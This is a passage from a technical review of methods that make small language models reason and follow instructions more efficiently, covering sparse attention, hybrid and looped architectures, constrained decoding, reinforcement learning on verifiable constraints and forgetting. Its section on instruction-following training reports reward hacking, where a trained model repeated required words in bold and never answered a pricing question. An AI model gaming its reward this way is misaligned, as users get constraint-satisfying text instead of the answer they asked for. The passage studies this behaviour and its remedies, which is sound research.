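Sparse attention reduces the reading by having each new token use only a limited number of cached tokens. If that limit is B, the work of attention grows with L × B instead of L². Sadhukhan and colleagues first tested an ideal version that always finds the tokens with the highest attention weights. Models using it solved up to 60 percentage points more problems than models using ordinary attention with the same compute budget when that budget was low, and about 5 points more when it was high. Models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters also became an efficient choice over a much wider range of budgets.

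These figures are upper limits because finding the best tokens exactly would take too much computation in practice, and the researchers chose the best settings for each problem after seeing the results. A practical version groups the cache into blocks, averages the keys in each block, and reads only the blocks whose averages best match the query. It still gained 45 points at low budgets and matched ordinary attention with 8.58 times fewer resources. Reading only the most recent tokens worked much worse, so the choice of tokens matters.

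The gain comes entirely from fitting more text into the same budget. Skipping part of the cache should not improve a model's results when the length and number of attempts stay the same. The speed results also come from extreme conditions. Qwen3-0.6B's roughly 26-fold increase in text per second is an estimate based on measurements of single layers, for a server with eight H200 chips handling 2,048 or 4,096 requests at a time. A single user would gain far less, and the phone would still have to store the whole cache because the software can't predict which blocks it will need.

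Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, which cuts the calculations outside attention by a factor of 10 to 20, but their caches do not shrink to match. Attention therefore takes up an even larger share of the work on a server. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the only mixture-of-experts model in the study, benefited from sparse attention in the same way as the others. On a consumer device with one user, reading fewer parameters per token matters more, which fits the speed Raschka found for a similar model.

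### Replacing most of the attention

A state-space layer keeps a summary of fixed size instead of a growing record. Each new token updates the summary, and the layer computes its output from the result:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, and yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the new input, hₜ is the summary after t tokens, and yₜ is the output. Aₜ controls how much of the old summary remains, Bₜ what the layer adds, and Cₜ what it reads out. The computation per token stays the same regardless of text length. But the layer can't return to an earlier token whose details have faded from the summary, so hybrid models keep some attention.

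In *M1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a 3-billion-parameter hybrid from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They replaced the attention in 22 of its 28 layers with Mamba, a widely used kind of state-space layer, cutting the cache to about a fifth of its original size. On a data-centre chip handling 512 requests at once, the hybrid wrote 4,096-token replies three times as fast as the Llama model. With 128 requests, its speed advantage grew with reply length, reaching 2.64 times.

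M1's hybrid design brought no gain in accuracy when Wang and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a transformer about half its size, at equal numbers of attempts. With one attempt per problem, M1 scored lower on four of five mathematics tests, including MATH-500 (81.7 percent against the transformer's 83.9) and AIME 2024 (23.0 percent against 28.9). With voting among 32 attempts, M1 still scored slightly lower on MATH-500, at 89.5 percent against 91.0.

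M1 has the advantage when time is the limit. At their highest speeds, M1 produced 15,169 tokens a second and the smaller transformer produced 7,263. M1 could write 32 attempts of 8,000 tokens in about 17 seconds, while the transformer would need about 35. When the researchers varied the length of a single attempt, M1 was more accurate for the same time at four of five lengths. They calculated these times from each model's highest total output across many requests, so the results don't show that M1 would be faster for one person on a phone.

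Training explains much of M1's accuracy, because its scores rose at each stage while its architecture stayed the same. After being trained to match the Llama model's token probabilities, M1 solved 38 percent of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2024. Fine-tuning on ordinary mathematics solutions raised its MATH-500 score to 45 percent, and fine-tuning on solutions from reasoning models raised the two scores to 74 and 17 percent. Reinforcement learning raised them to 82 and 23 percent. The transformer it was compared with was trained on over a trillion tokens of mathematics, while M1's whole conversion used fewer than 50 billion tokens. A fair test of the architecture would need a transformer and a hybrid of the same size with the same training.

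### Dropping attempts that look doubtful

Falcon-H1R-7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, runs attention and Mamba side by side within its layers. In *Falcon-H1R*, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) report that the model produced 20 to 100 percent more text per second than Qwen3-8B when replies were long and requests were processed in larger batches. They then used this speed to make up to 512 attempts per problem with DeepConf, an existing method.

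DeepConf first completes 16 attempts and uses the model's token probabilities to set a minimum confidence. It then starts the other 496 and stops any attempt whose average confidence over the latest 2,048 tokens falls below that minimum. It then takes a vote among the surviving answers. The table gives the percent accuracy with one attempt and with DeepConf, and the total tokens for the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

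| Model | Design | AIME 2025: one / DeepConf | GPQA-Diamond: one / DeepConf | AIME tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B | Hybrid | 83.1 / 96.7 | 61.3 / 70.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Transformer | 65.8 / 80.0 | 61.2 / 60.9 | 177.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Transformer | 75.8 / 82.8 | 61.4 / 59.9 | 174.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Transformer | 71.0 / 86.7 | 67.3 / 70.1 | 174.8 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Hybrid | – / 43.3 | – / 61.1 | 166.8 |

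On AIME 2025, extra attempts raised Falcon-H1R's score by 13.6 points and Qwen3-8B's by 14.2, so most of Falcon's lead was already present on the first attempt. The difference was clearer on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where Falcon-H1R gained 8.9 points from the same method while both 8-billion-parameter transformers lost slightly. Chaabane and colleagues attribute Falcon's gain to its well-calibrated confidence, but a model could acquire such calibration as easily through training as through its architecture.

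Nemotron-H-8B, a hybrid from Nvidia, used more tokens than Falcon-H1R and scored less than half as much on AIME 2025, so mixing attention with state-space layers does not by itself produce a strong reasoner. Chaabane and colleagues attribute most of Falcon-H1R's reasoning gains to supervised fine-tuning on 3.1 million examples, and they did not train a transformer on the same examples for comparison. Training probably also explains why Falcon-H1R scored 53.4 on IFBench, the newer test of verifiable constraints, while Qwen3-8B scored 35.3.

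This much computation is far beyond a phone. Falcon-H1R generated about 3.2 million tokens for each AIME problem, even with doubtful attempts cut short. Generating that many tokens one after another would take almost 19 hours at 47 tokens a second, the speed Google lists for the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B.

### Running the same layers again

A looped model passes each token through the same stack of layers several times before it predicts the next token. This adds computation without adding parameters or generating more text. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two such models, named Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Both normally run four loops.

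The models can also stop early. After each loop, a small added component called an exit gate estimates the probability of stopping there, and the software stops once the combined probability passes a threshold q:

stop at the first loop n where 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ) ≥ q

λₙ is the gate's estimate after loop n. If λ₁ is 0.2, λ₂ is 0.5 and q is 0.5, the combined probability is 0.2 after the first loop and 0.6 after the second. That is above q, so the model stops after two loops. On MMLU, the model scored about 66 percent with a specially trained gate and an average of 2.5 loops, compared with roughly 67 percent with four loops.

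A model that runs four loops would normally need four caches. Zhu and colleagues found that their model needs all four while it reads the prompt but can keep only the last loop's cache while it writes. Keeping only that cache lowered its score from 78.9 to 78.85 percent on GSM8K and from 82.4 to 80.4 percent on MATH-500. Keeping only the first loop's cache ruined the results.

The Ouro models trained for reasoning did well for their size. The 1.4-billion model solved 65.0 percent of AIME 2024 problems with one attempt, compared with 32.0 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and 61.3 percent for Qwen3-4B. The 2.6-billion model slightly beat Qwen3-8B on OlympiadBench, another mathematics test, but trailed it by 8 points on AIME 2024 and 16 on AIME 2025, and also scored lower on GPQA-Diamond's science questions. Ouro's gains are in accuracy at equal numbers of attempts, unlike those from sparse attention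 or M1.

It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from looping, because Ouro's training mix was rich in mathematics and worked solutions, and Zhu and colleagues did not train an ordinary model of the same size on the same 7.7 trillion tokens. Their small controlled experiments are better evidence. In one, models with 1 to 40 million parameters memorised invented biographies. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of information per parameter, so looping did not increase the number of facts a model could store.

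In a second experiment, models evaluated nested arithmetic expressions without writing any steps. On the longest expressions, a two-layer model scored 7.5 percent when it ran once and 78.0 percent when it looped six times. An ordinary twelve-layer model, which does the same number of layer computations as the looped model, scored 34.8 percent. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that combine three facts. Looping therefore seems to help a model use what it knows, but it is unlikely to help when a small model lacks a necessary fact.

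### Safety and visibility

Ouro also became less likely to comply with harmful requests as it ran more loops. Zhu and colleagues tested this on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4o rating each reply from 1 to 5. The improvement continued up to eight loops, although the models had trained mainly with four. In a plot of the 1.4-billion-parameter model's internal activations, harmful requests appeared more clearly separated from harmless ones with more loops.

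After reasoning training, the 1.4-billion model received the worst rating on 0.9 percent of its replies and the 2.6-billion model on 0.3 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Those percentages represent three replies, one reply and three replies, which are too few to rank the models. HEx-PHI contains no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the extra loops also make a model refuse requests it should help with. A developer also couldn't keep adding loops to make a model safer, because accuracy falls after the fourth or fifth.

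Reasoning in loops also leaves nothing for a user to read. Zhu and colleagues argue that the hidden steps are at least genuine, because the model's answers change from loop to loop. When the model judged whether the questions in each of 1,000 pairs were equivalent, its answers after the second and fourth loops agreed only 36 percent of the time. By contrast, a simple classifier could predict Qwen3-4B-Thinking's final answer almost perfectly from its activations before it wrote a trace. The changes show that later loops affect the answer, but a user still can't see why the answer changed or whether the reasons were good.

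### When more loops stop helping

Ouro's scores rise steeply at first and then decline. The table gives them in percent, and "Thinking" marks the versions with reasoning training.

| Model and test | 1 loop | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| 1.4B Thinking, AIME 2025 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 38.0 |
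| 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2025 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 24.3 |
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |

The low scores with one loop exaggerate the benefit of looping, because a model trained to use four loops hasn't finished its computation after one. An ordinary model of the same size would score much higher. Scores also decline at the highest loop counts, so a user can't keep improving accuracy by adding loops.

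Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, traced the decline to the way a model's internal state moves from loop to loop. In tiny models that learned to add four-digit numbers, some designs let the state grow without limit, and others kept it bounded but let it settle on wrong answers. Ideally, the state would settle on a good answer and stay there. Whether it stays depends on how a loop changes a small deviation e from that resting point:

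deviation after k more loops ≈ Jᵏe

J is the matrix that describes how one loop changes a small deviation. If its largest eigenvalue has a size of 0.8, the deviation shrinks to about 41 percent of its original size after four loops, and at 1.2 it roughly doubles. The researchers therefore penalized this value during training and randomly varied the number of loops. On GSM8K, Ouro-1.4B fell 20.47 percent from its peak by the eighth loop, while their version fell 8.26 percent from a peak that was 4.01 percent higher. The training made loops beyond the peak less harmful, but they still didn't help.

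The limit came even earlier in a comparison with matched training. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained four 7-billion-parameter programming models from scratch on 18 trillion tokens, using one to four loops, and gave them the same fine-tuning. The table shows their scores in percent. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software repairs.

| Test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
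|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.0 | 64.4 | 27.6 | 22.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.4 | 35.4 | 28.6 | 24.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 | 76.8 |
| Average of ten tests | 38.0 | 46.5 | 36.9 | 34.3 |

The four models shared the same data, so the gain from the second loop is good evidence that architecture had an effect. But the extra loop also added training computation, so the comparison did not hold computation equal. The losses from a third and fourth loop may be specific to this design. To run loops at the same time, the design gives each token the previous loop's result for the preceding token instead of the result for the token itself. This mismatch stays about the same size at every loop, while the benefit shrinks. Ouro, which runs its loops one after another, kept improving until the third, fourth or fifth loop, depending on the model and the test.

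Looped models still benefit from writing out their reasoning. Further training to reason in text raised the two-loop model's score on LiveCodeBench from 35.4 to 62.3 percent. Written reasoning reportedly did not help the one-loop model on such tasks, which would be surprising as a general rule, given how much it helps other small models on hard problems.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared looped and ordinary models at equal training cost. In 116 training runs, every model did the same number of layer computations per token, but the looped ones reused a shared block of layers two, four or eight times. The results fit a simple rule:

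effective parameters = parameters used once + r^φ × parameters in the loop

Here r is the number of loops. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if φ were 0, the repeats would add nothing. The measured φ was 0.46, so four loops were equivalent to about 1.9 different blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. Better connections between the loops raised φ to 0.65. A common shortcut that trains only the later loops lowered φ to 0.38.

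A rough application of the rule makes Ouro-1.4B, which loops all its layers four times, equivalent to a 2.6-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues claim that it matches 4-billion-parameter models on most tests. Better data may explain some of the difference, or looping may help reasoning more than it helps text prediction. Schwethelm and colleagues could not tell whether it does, because their models were too small to show reliable differences on reasoning tasks.

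On a phone, looping mainly saves memory but makes the model slower. The 410-million-parameter model takes up about 30 percent less space than its 580-million-parameter equivalent but does as much calculation per token as a billion-parameter model. Looping is therefore a reasonable choice only when a slightly larger model will not fit.

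## What training improves instruction following, and at what cost?

Reinforcement learning in which a program checks the output makes small models much better at following verifiable constraints, including kinds that were not in the training data. The main drawback is that a model can learn to satisfy the constraints while answering the request less well. Later training for another purpose can undo the gains, and can even stop a reasoning model from reasoning. The software around the model can enforce some constraints without any training.

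### Blocking tokens that break a format

Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model writes. Before each token, the software works out which tokens the format allows next and gives all the others a probability of zero. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example of JSON, where an opening brace can be followed only by a quotation mark, which starts a field name, or a closing brace, which ends an empty object. The same method could enforce the car owner's ban on commas by blocking every token that contains one. The model then couldn't write "$1,260" and would probably write "$1260" instead.

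This guarantees only the form of a finished reply. The model may still fail to finish, or the text may mean the wrong thing (*Decode-Time Grammars*, 2026). *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) measured form and content separately on 14 tasks, such as copying the details of a receipt into JSON. Each task had a schema, which lists the required fields and what each may contain. The table shows the results in percent, without and with constrained decoding.

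| Model | Parameters | Valid format | Correct content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 92.9 / 100 | 87.1 / 94.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1B | 78.6 / 100 | 77.1 / 98.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3B | 78.6 / 100 | 77.7 / 99.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 92.9 / 100 | 92.9 / 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

There were only 14 tasks, so 78.6 percent is 11 valid replies. Content improved along with format because many errors were prices written as text instead of numbers, which the schema forbids. Other errors remained. One task required a web search and an email, but the schema also accepted a single action, and Qwen3-0.6B only searched, with or without the constraint. Llama 3.2 1B produced both actions under the constraint, but its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

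Forcing a format can also make the content worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 requests to put a meeting in a calendar. Every reply was valid JSON whether the prompt merely asked for the format or the software enforced it, but the share of correct replies fell from 91.5 percent to 48.0 percent with enforcement. All 104 failures with enforcement included a wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Because every failure involved the same field, the drop may reflect a quirk of that field in this schema more than a general weakness of small models.

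Ray also tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on short puzzles. Enforcing the format lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7 to 11.0 percent, but the share that was both correct and usable by other software fell only from 12.0 to 11.0 percent, because many of the correct answers given without enforcement were in broken JSON. The puzzles often required reasoning, while several of Chavan's tasks only required copying, which may explain why enforcement helped in Chavan's study and hurt in Ray's. Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and enforcing the format only when it writes the final answer. This also avoids a problem described in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), where enforcing a JSON grammar from the start blocks the markers a model needs to call a tool.

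### Trying again until a program accepts

An app can also let the model write freely, check the reply with a program and ask for another if it fails. If each attempt passes with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is:

pass rate after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, a model that passes 60 percent of the time would reach 94 percent with three attempts and 99 percent with five. But attempts at the same prompt tend to fail together. If a model passes half of its prompts 95 percent of the time and the other half 25 percent of the time, its average is still 60 percent, but three attempts raise it to only 79 percent. Chavan found that format failures persisted when the software sampled tokens more randomly, so retries would add little for those tasks. Retries help more on IFEval, where Peng, Qi and colleagues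 (2025) found in *VERIF* that 64 attempts raised the pass rate of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters by more than 20 percent. Retries also worked well on the reworded IFEval prompts described earlier.

Neither method helps with instructions that a program can't check, such as explaining the quote kindly or leaving out jargon, or with valid JSON that contains the wrong total, so those cases depend on the model itself.

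### One round of reinforcement learning

Suppose the car owner's request becomes a training example: "Explain this quote in at most 40 words, without commas, and include the word 'warranty'." The model writes several replies, and a program gives each one a point for every rule it meets. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each reply with the others:

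advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

| Reply | At most 40 words | No commas | Includes "warranty" | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 3 | +1.41 |
| B | yes | no | yes | 2 | 0 |
| C | no | yes | yes | 2 | 0 |
| D | yes | no | no | 1 | −1.41 |

The update makes the tokens of reply A more likely and those of reply D less likely. Replies B and C have no direct effect because their scores match the average. If all four replies had the same score, the model would learn nothing from this prompt, so the method needs prompts that the model sometimes gets right. Every token in a reply shares the same advantage, so the method also doesn't separate the words that raised the score from the rest. The program never checks the explanation, so a reply of just "warranty" would score 3.

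*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 16 replies per prompt and about 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. Training took about a day on eight data-centre processors, which is a modest amount of computing for a developer but far more than a phone could handle.

### New constraints and what carries over

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test how much high IFEval scores depend on practice with that benchmark's 25 types of constraint. It adds 58 new types to 300 previously unpublished requests from real users. One requires two statements for every question, and others involve counting, copying or unusual formats. The 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 82.4 percent on IFEval but only 28.9 percent on IFBench. Some of this gap exists because the new constraints are harder, so it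 doesn't measure overfitting alone.

To train models for the new test, the researchers wrote 29 more types of constraint that appear in neither benchmark and combined them with IFEval's. The table gives the percentage of prompts the models passed before and after training. Raw models have no scores before training because they can't yet answer in the required chat format.

| Starting model | IFEval before / after | IFBench before / after |
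|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference tuning | 81.1 / 92.2 | 25.5 / 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 74.7 / 89.1 | 31.3 / 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | – / 88.2 | – / 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raw | – / 87.8 | – / 53.7 |

The gains on IFBench matter more because none of its constraints appeared in training. Tülu's score on constraints about particular words rose from 7.0 to 48.1 percent, but its counting score rose only from 45.3 to 53.1 percent. The raw models scored highest on IFBench after training, which Pyatkin and colleagues attribute to the reasoning these models wrote before answering. That explanation is uncertain because the models also had a different starting point and a much higher length limit.

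Several choices in the training data affected how well the skill carried over:

- **More rules per prompt.** Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, although IFEval has at most three and IFBench at most two.
- **A wide range of values.** A model that had practised limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one that had practised the same range as the test. Practising a range wider than the test's worked as well as matching it, and often better.
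- **Length and keywords.** Leaving out these kinds of constraint lowered IFEval scores the most. Leaving out rules about capital letters or simple formats made little difference, so the model could pick those up from other training.
- **Conversations as well as single requests.** A model trained only on conversations, in which the user asks for an earlier reply to be rewritten under a new rule, became worse at single requests. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, mixing the two kinds gave the best IFBench scores on both.

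The researchers also compared GRPO with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of finished replies. In each pair, one reply met every constraint and the other broke at least one. With the same starting model and prompts, GRPO scored 9 to 10 points higher on IFEval. On IFBench it led by only 1.3 to 3.4 points, or about four to ten prompts, which could be chance. Preference pairs were also hard to collect. Of the replies from five existing models that met every constraint, 54 percent were to prompts with one constraint and only 2 percent were to prompts with five. GRPO can still learn from a prompt when no reply meets every constraint, as long as some replies meet more constraints than others.

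### When the rules crowd out the answer

The training made Tülu's replies worse in other ways. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares replies with those of a reference model, Tülu's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. GPT-4.1, judging without seeing the constraints, also preferred the replies from before the training. In the worst example, the prompt asked for the most profitable price for a shop's flowers, along with a minimum length and several required words. The trained model repeated the required words in bold and did not answer the question. Tülu's scores on school arithmetic and general knowledge fell by only 1 to 2 points.

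This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by the letter of the reward while missing its purpose. Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent it with a second model that rates the overall quality of each reply. If a reply earned a constraint score V above zero, the training adjusted its reward:

reward = V + 1 if the quality rating is above 7, otherwise V − 0.5

In the adjusted run, AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFEval ended at 86.1 percent instead of 92.2, and IFBench at 30 percent instead of 44.6, so most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints disappeared. That run also used half as many replies per prompt and stopped after 1,100 steps, so the quality rating may not explain the whole difference.

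A remedy that needs less compute may keep more of the gain. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) adds a bonus for replies that the model would have been likely to give before training, given the request alone. A string of required words would earn little, since it is an unlikely answer to a question about flowers. In models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, training with this bonus raised IFBench scores and kept quality near or above its earlier level. The order of the training stages may matter too. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on constraints taught a 70-billion-parameter model to give short, poor replies. A later round of preference tuning raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4 and changed its IFEval score by less than a point.

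### A judge for rules that need judgement

Programs can check a reply's length and keywords but not whether its tone is friendly, so Peng and colleagues combined two kinds of check in a method called VerIF. A program checks the hard constraints, which cover length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B judges the soft ones, such as style and content. Each check gives a 1 if the reply meets every constraint of its kind and a 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

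The training set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. A language model wrote the constraints by describing ones that existing replies already met, which avoids impossible combinations. Training raised the IFEval score of an early 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, from 68.4 to 84.5 percent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 59.9 to 75.6 percent. Both models also improved at following system prompts and at conversations in several languages, although all the training examples were single requests in English.

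Peng and colleagues then removed parts of the check and trained the Tülu model again. The table gives the results in percent. Multi-IF tests verifiable constraints over three conversation turns, and the score shown is from the last turn. CFBench covers a broad mix of constraints.

| Check used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
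| Program for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Program for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Program for hard constraints, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Training on soft constraints alone raised the IFEval score by almost 8 points, although IFEval tests only hard ones, so following the two kinds must take some of the same skills. Training on hard constraints alone lowered the CFBench score by 4 points, which fits the reward hacking that Pyatkin and colleagues saw. But about 78 percent of the constraints in this dataset are soft, so the program had little to check. The result doesn't show that checking by program works poorly for training on data with more hard constraints.

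The judge also needs a lot of computing power. QwQ-32B occupied eight processors, and waiting for its verdicts took about 80 percent of the time in each training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts needed one processor. The Tülu model scored 80.0 percent on IFEval when trained with this smaller judge, compared with 77.1 percent when the smaller judge had not been trained on those verdicts.

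Peng and colleagues report that VerIF left general abilities intact. Their Tülu model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, while their DeepSeek model's fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. The Tülu gain is weaker evidence against a loss of quality than it seems, because that model had not yet had preference tuning and so had little reply quality to lose. The Tülu model in the other study started after preference tuning, and its score fell to 21.3, close to the 22.0 that Peng and colleagues' model reached. A fairer test would apply VerIF to a model that already writes good replies.

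### What further training makes a model forget

A developer who adapts a small model to a new subject may damage its other abilities, including instruction following. Kwon and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained a model to obey instructions in its traces and its accuracy fell. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured such losses in almost 30 pairs of models, before and after further training. They counted the questions that a model got right before and wrong afterwards, because an average can hide these losses when the model also learns new answers. They then subtracted the number expected from guessing:

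expected by chance = (1 − a) ÷ (m − 1) × (1 − b)

Here a is the accuracy before training, b is the accuracy afterwards and m is the number of options per question. If accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent on four-option questions, about 2 percent of the questions would change from right to wrong because the model guessed correctly before training but not afterwards.

Larger models usually forgot somewhat less. Instruction-tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters forgot little when developers trained them on a small set of worked solutions. Among models trained on large datasets, those trained on a broad mix of subjects had low to moderate losses, while those trained only on code forgot much more. Some of the code models' loss was a failure to follow instructions, because they answered with a number when the question asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a program. Averaging a model's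 parameters with those of its earlier version did not reliably reduce forgetting. The released models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size or data.

Other studies disagree about whether smaller models forget more. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most abilities. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) also found severe forgetting in a 14-billion-parameter model, and traced it largely to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Most of the forgetting appeared in tests that require a written reply, including IFEval. A suitable learning rate prevented most of it, with similar gains on the new task. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect more forgetting in small models. A small model trained on a very large dataset may have no spare capacity, so new information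 has to overwrite old. Mixing some of the original pretraining data into the new training greatly reduced forgetting, but developers who download a model rarely have that data.

### Reasoning traces that disappear

Ordinary fine-tuning can teach a reasoning model to skip its reasoning trace, because most example replies contain only an answer. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate traces. They then counted how often each model wrote a valid trace, one that was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer.

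Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B ended up writing no valid traces on chemistry questions, yet their accuracy there rose to between 50 and 57 percent, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the damage. The damage also spread to other subjects. On GSM8K's school arithmetic, Qwen3-8B could still reason well but no longer did so reliably, writing a valid trace for only 60 percent of the problems. It solved 80 percent of the problems overall and 98 percent of those with a valid trace, which implies that it solved about 53 percent of the rest.

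Results depended heavily on how the training data represented the missing trace. On GSM8K, Llama-R1-8B kept valid traces in all its replies when the training examples contained an empty thinking block, but in only 58 percent when they contained no block. For Qwen3-8B, the empty block, which is that model's default, did more harm than omitting the block.

A simple remedy is to keep the empty block in the examples but leave it out of the loss, the quantity training tries to reduce, so the model isn't trained to write empty traces. This preserved most traces on arithmetic and code for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, but Qwen3-8B learned less chemistry, peaking at 44 to 47 percent. Adding traces written by GPT-5-mini, a larger OpenAI model, let Qwen3-8B reach 55 percent and keep its traces. The same method failed for Olmo-3-7B, which then wrote valid traces on only 22 percent of arithmetic problems,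 mostly because it left traces unfinished. The tests used 256 questions per subject and greedy decoding, which can itself make traces repeat or run on, so the rates may differ in normal use.

### Reasoning that later training suppresses

Reasoning can also break down when the model still starts a trace. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The training adjusted only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and left the original ones fixed. One version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 different solutions once each, in the same number of updates. Both then solved about 95 percent of 221 test problems.

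Sheikh next gave both versions ordinary instruction tuning on 8,544 everyday requests. The version that had seen each solution once still solved 94.8 percent, while the repeated version fell to 86.0 percent. A shorter stage at three times the learning rate lowered the repeated version's score to 59.3 percent. The software opened the thinking block for the model in every test, so skipping the trace does not fully explain these losses. The model often gave up after a few lines or repeated itself in loops.

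A third version trained on the same 579 problems just as often, but with a different correct solution each time, and lost no points. The damage therefore came from repeating the same solutions, not from having few problems. The size of the effect is uncertain, since in repeated runs of the harsher stage, the version trained on repeated solutions lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the version trained on each solution once.

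The loss was easy to reverse. Five updates on 160 new worked solutions closed 98 percent of the gap that the harsher stage had opened. Twenty updates on reasoned replies to everyday requests, with almost no mathematics, worked equally well, so the model must have lost the habit of reasoning through to an answer rather than its mathematical ability. Quick recovery may be less likely without an adapter, because full fine-tuning changes the original parameters. The loss was also easy to largely prevent in a gentler round of instruction tuning, where taking 6.25 percent of the examples from the old solutions cut the extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1.

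### Repair with on-policy distillation

A developer can also use the earlier version of a model to repair the later one. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own reply, and a teacher model reads it and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training then reduces the difference:

penalty for a token = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own replies and is penalised for each token to which it gave a higher probability than the teacher model would have. If the student gave a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher would have given it 5 percent, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If they agree, the penalty is zero. Ordinary distillation trains the student on text the teacher wrote, so the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning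 uses the student's own replies but gives only one score for each reply. On-policy distillation needs less computation because it gives feedback on every token. According to figures from Qwen's developers, it improved an 8-billion-parameter model more on competition mathematics than reinforcement learning did, with a tenth of the processor time.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes the best-known repair experiment. The company wanted Qwen3-8B to learn the contents of its internal documents and still behave as an assistant. The table shows the model's scores in percent after each kind of training.

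| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The 70/30 version after on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

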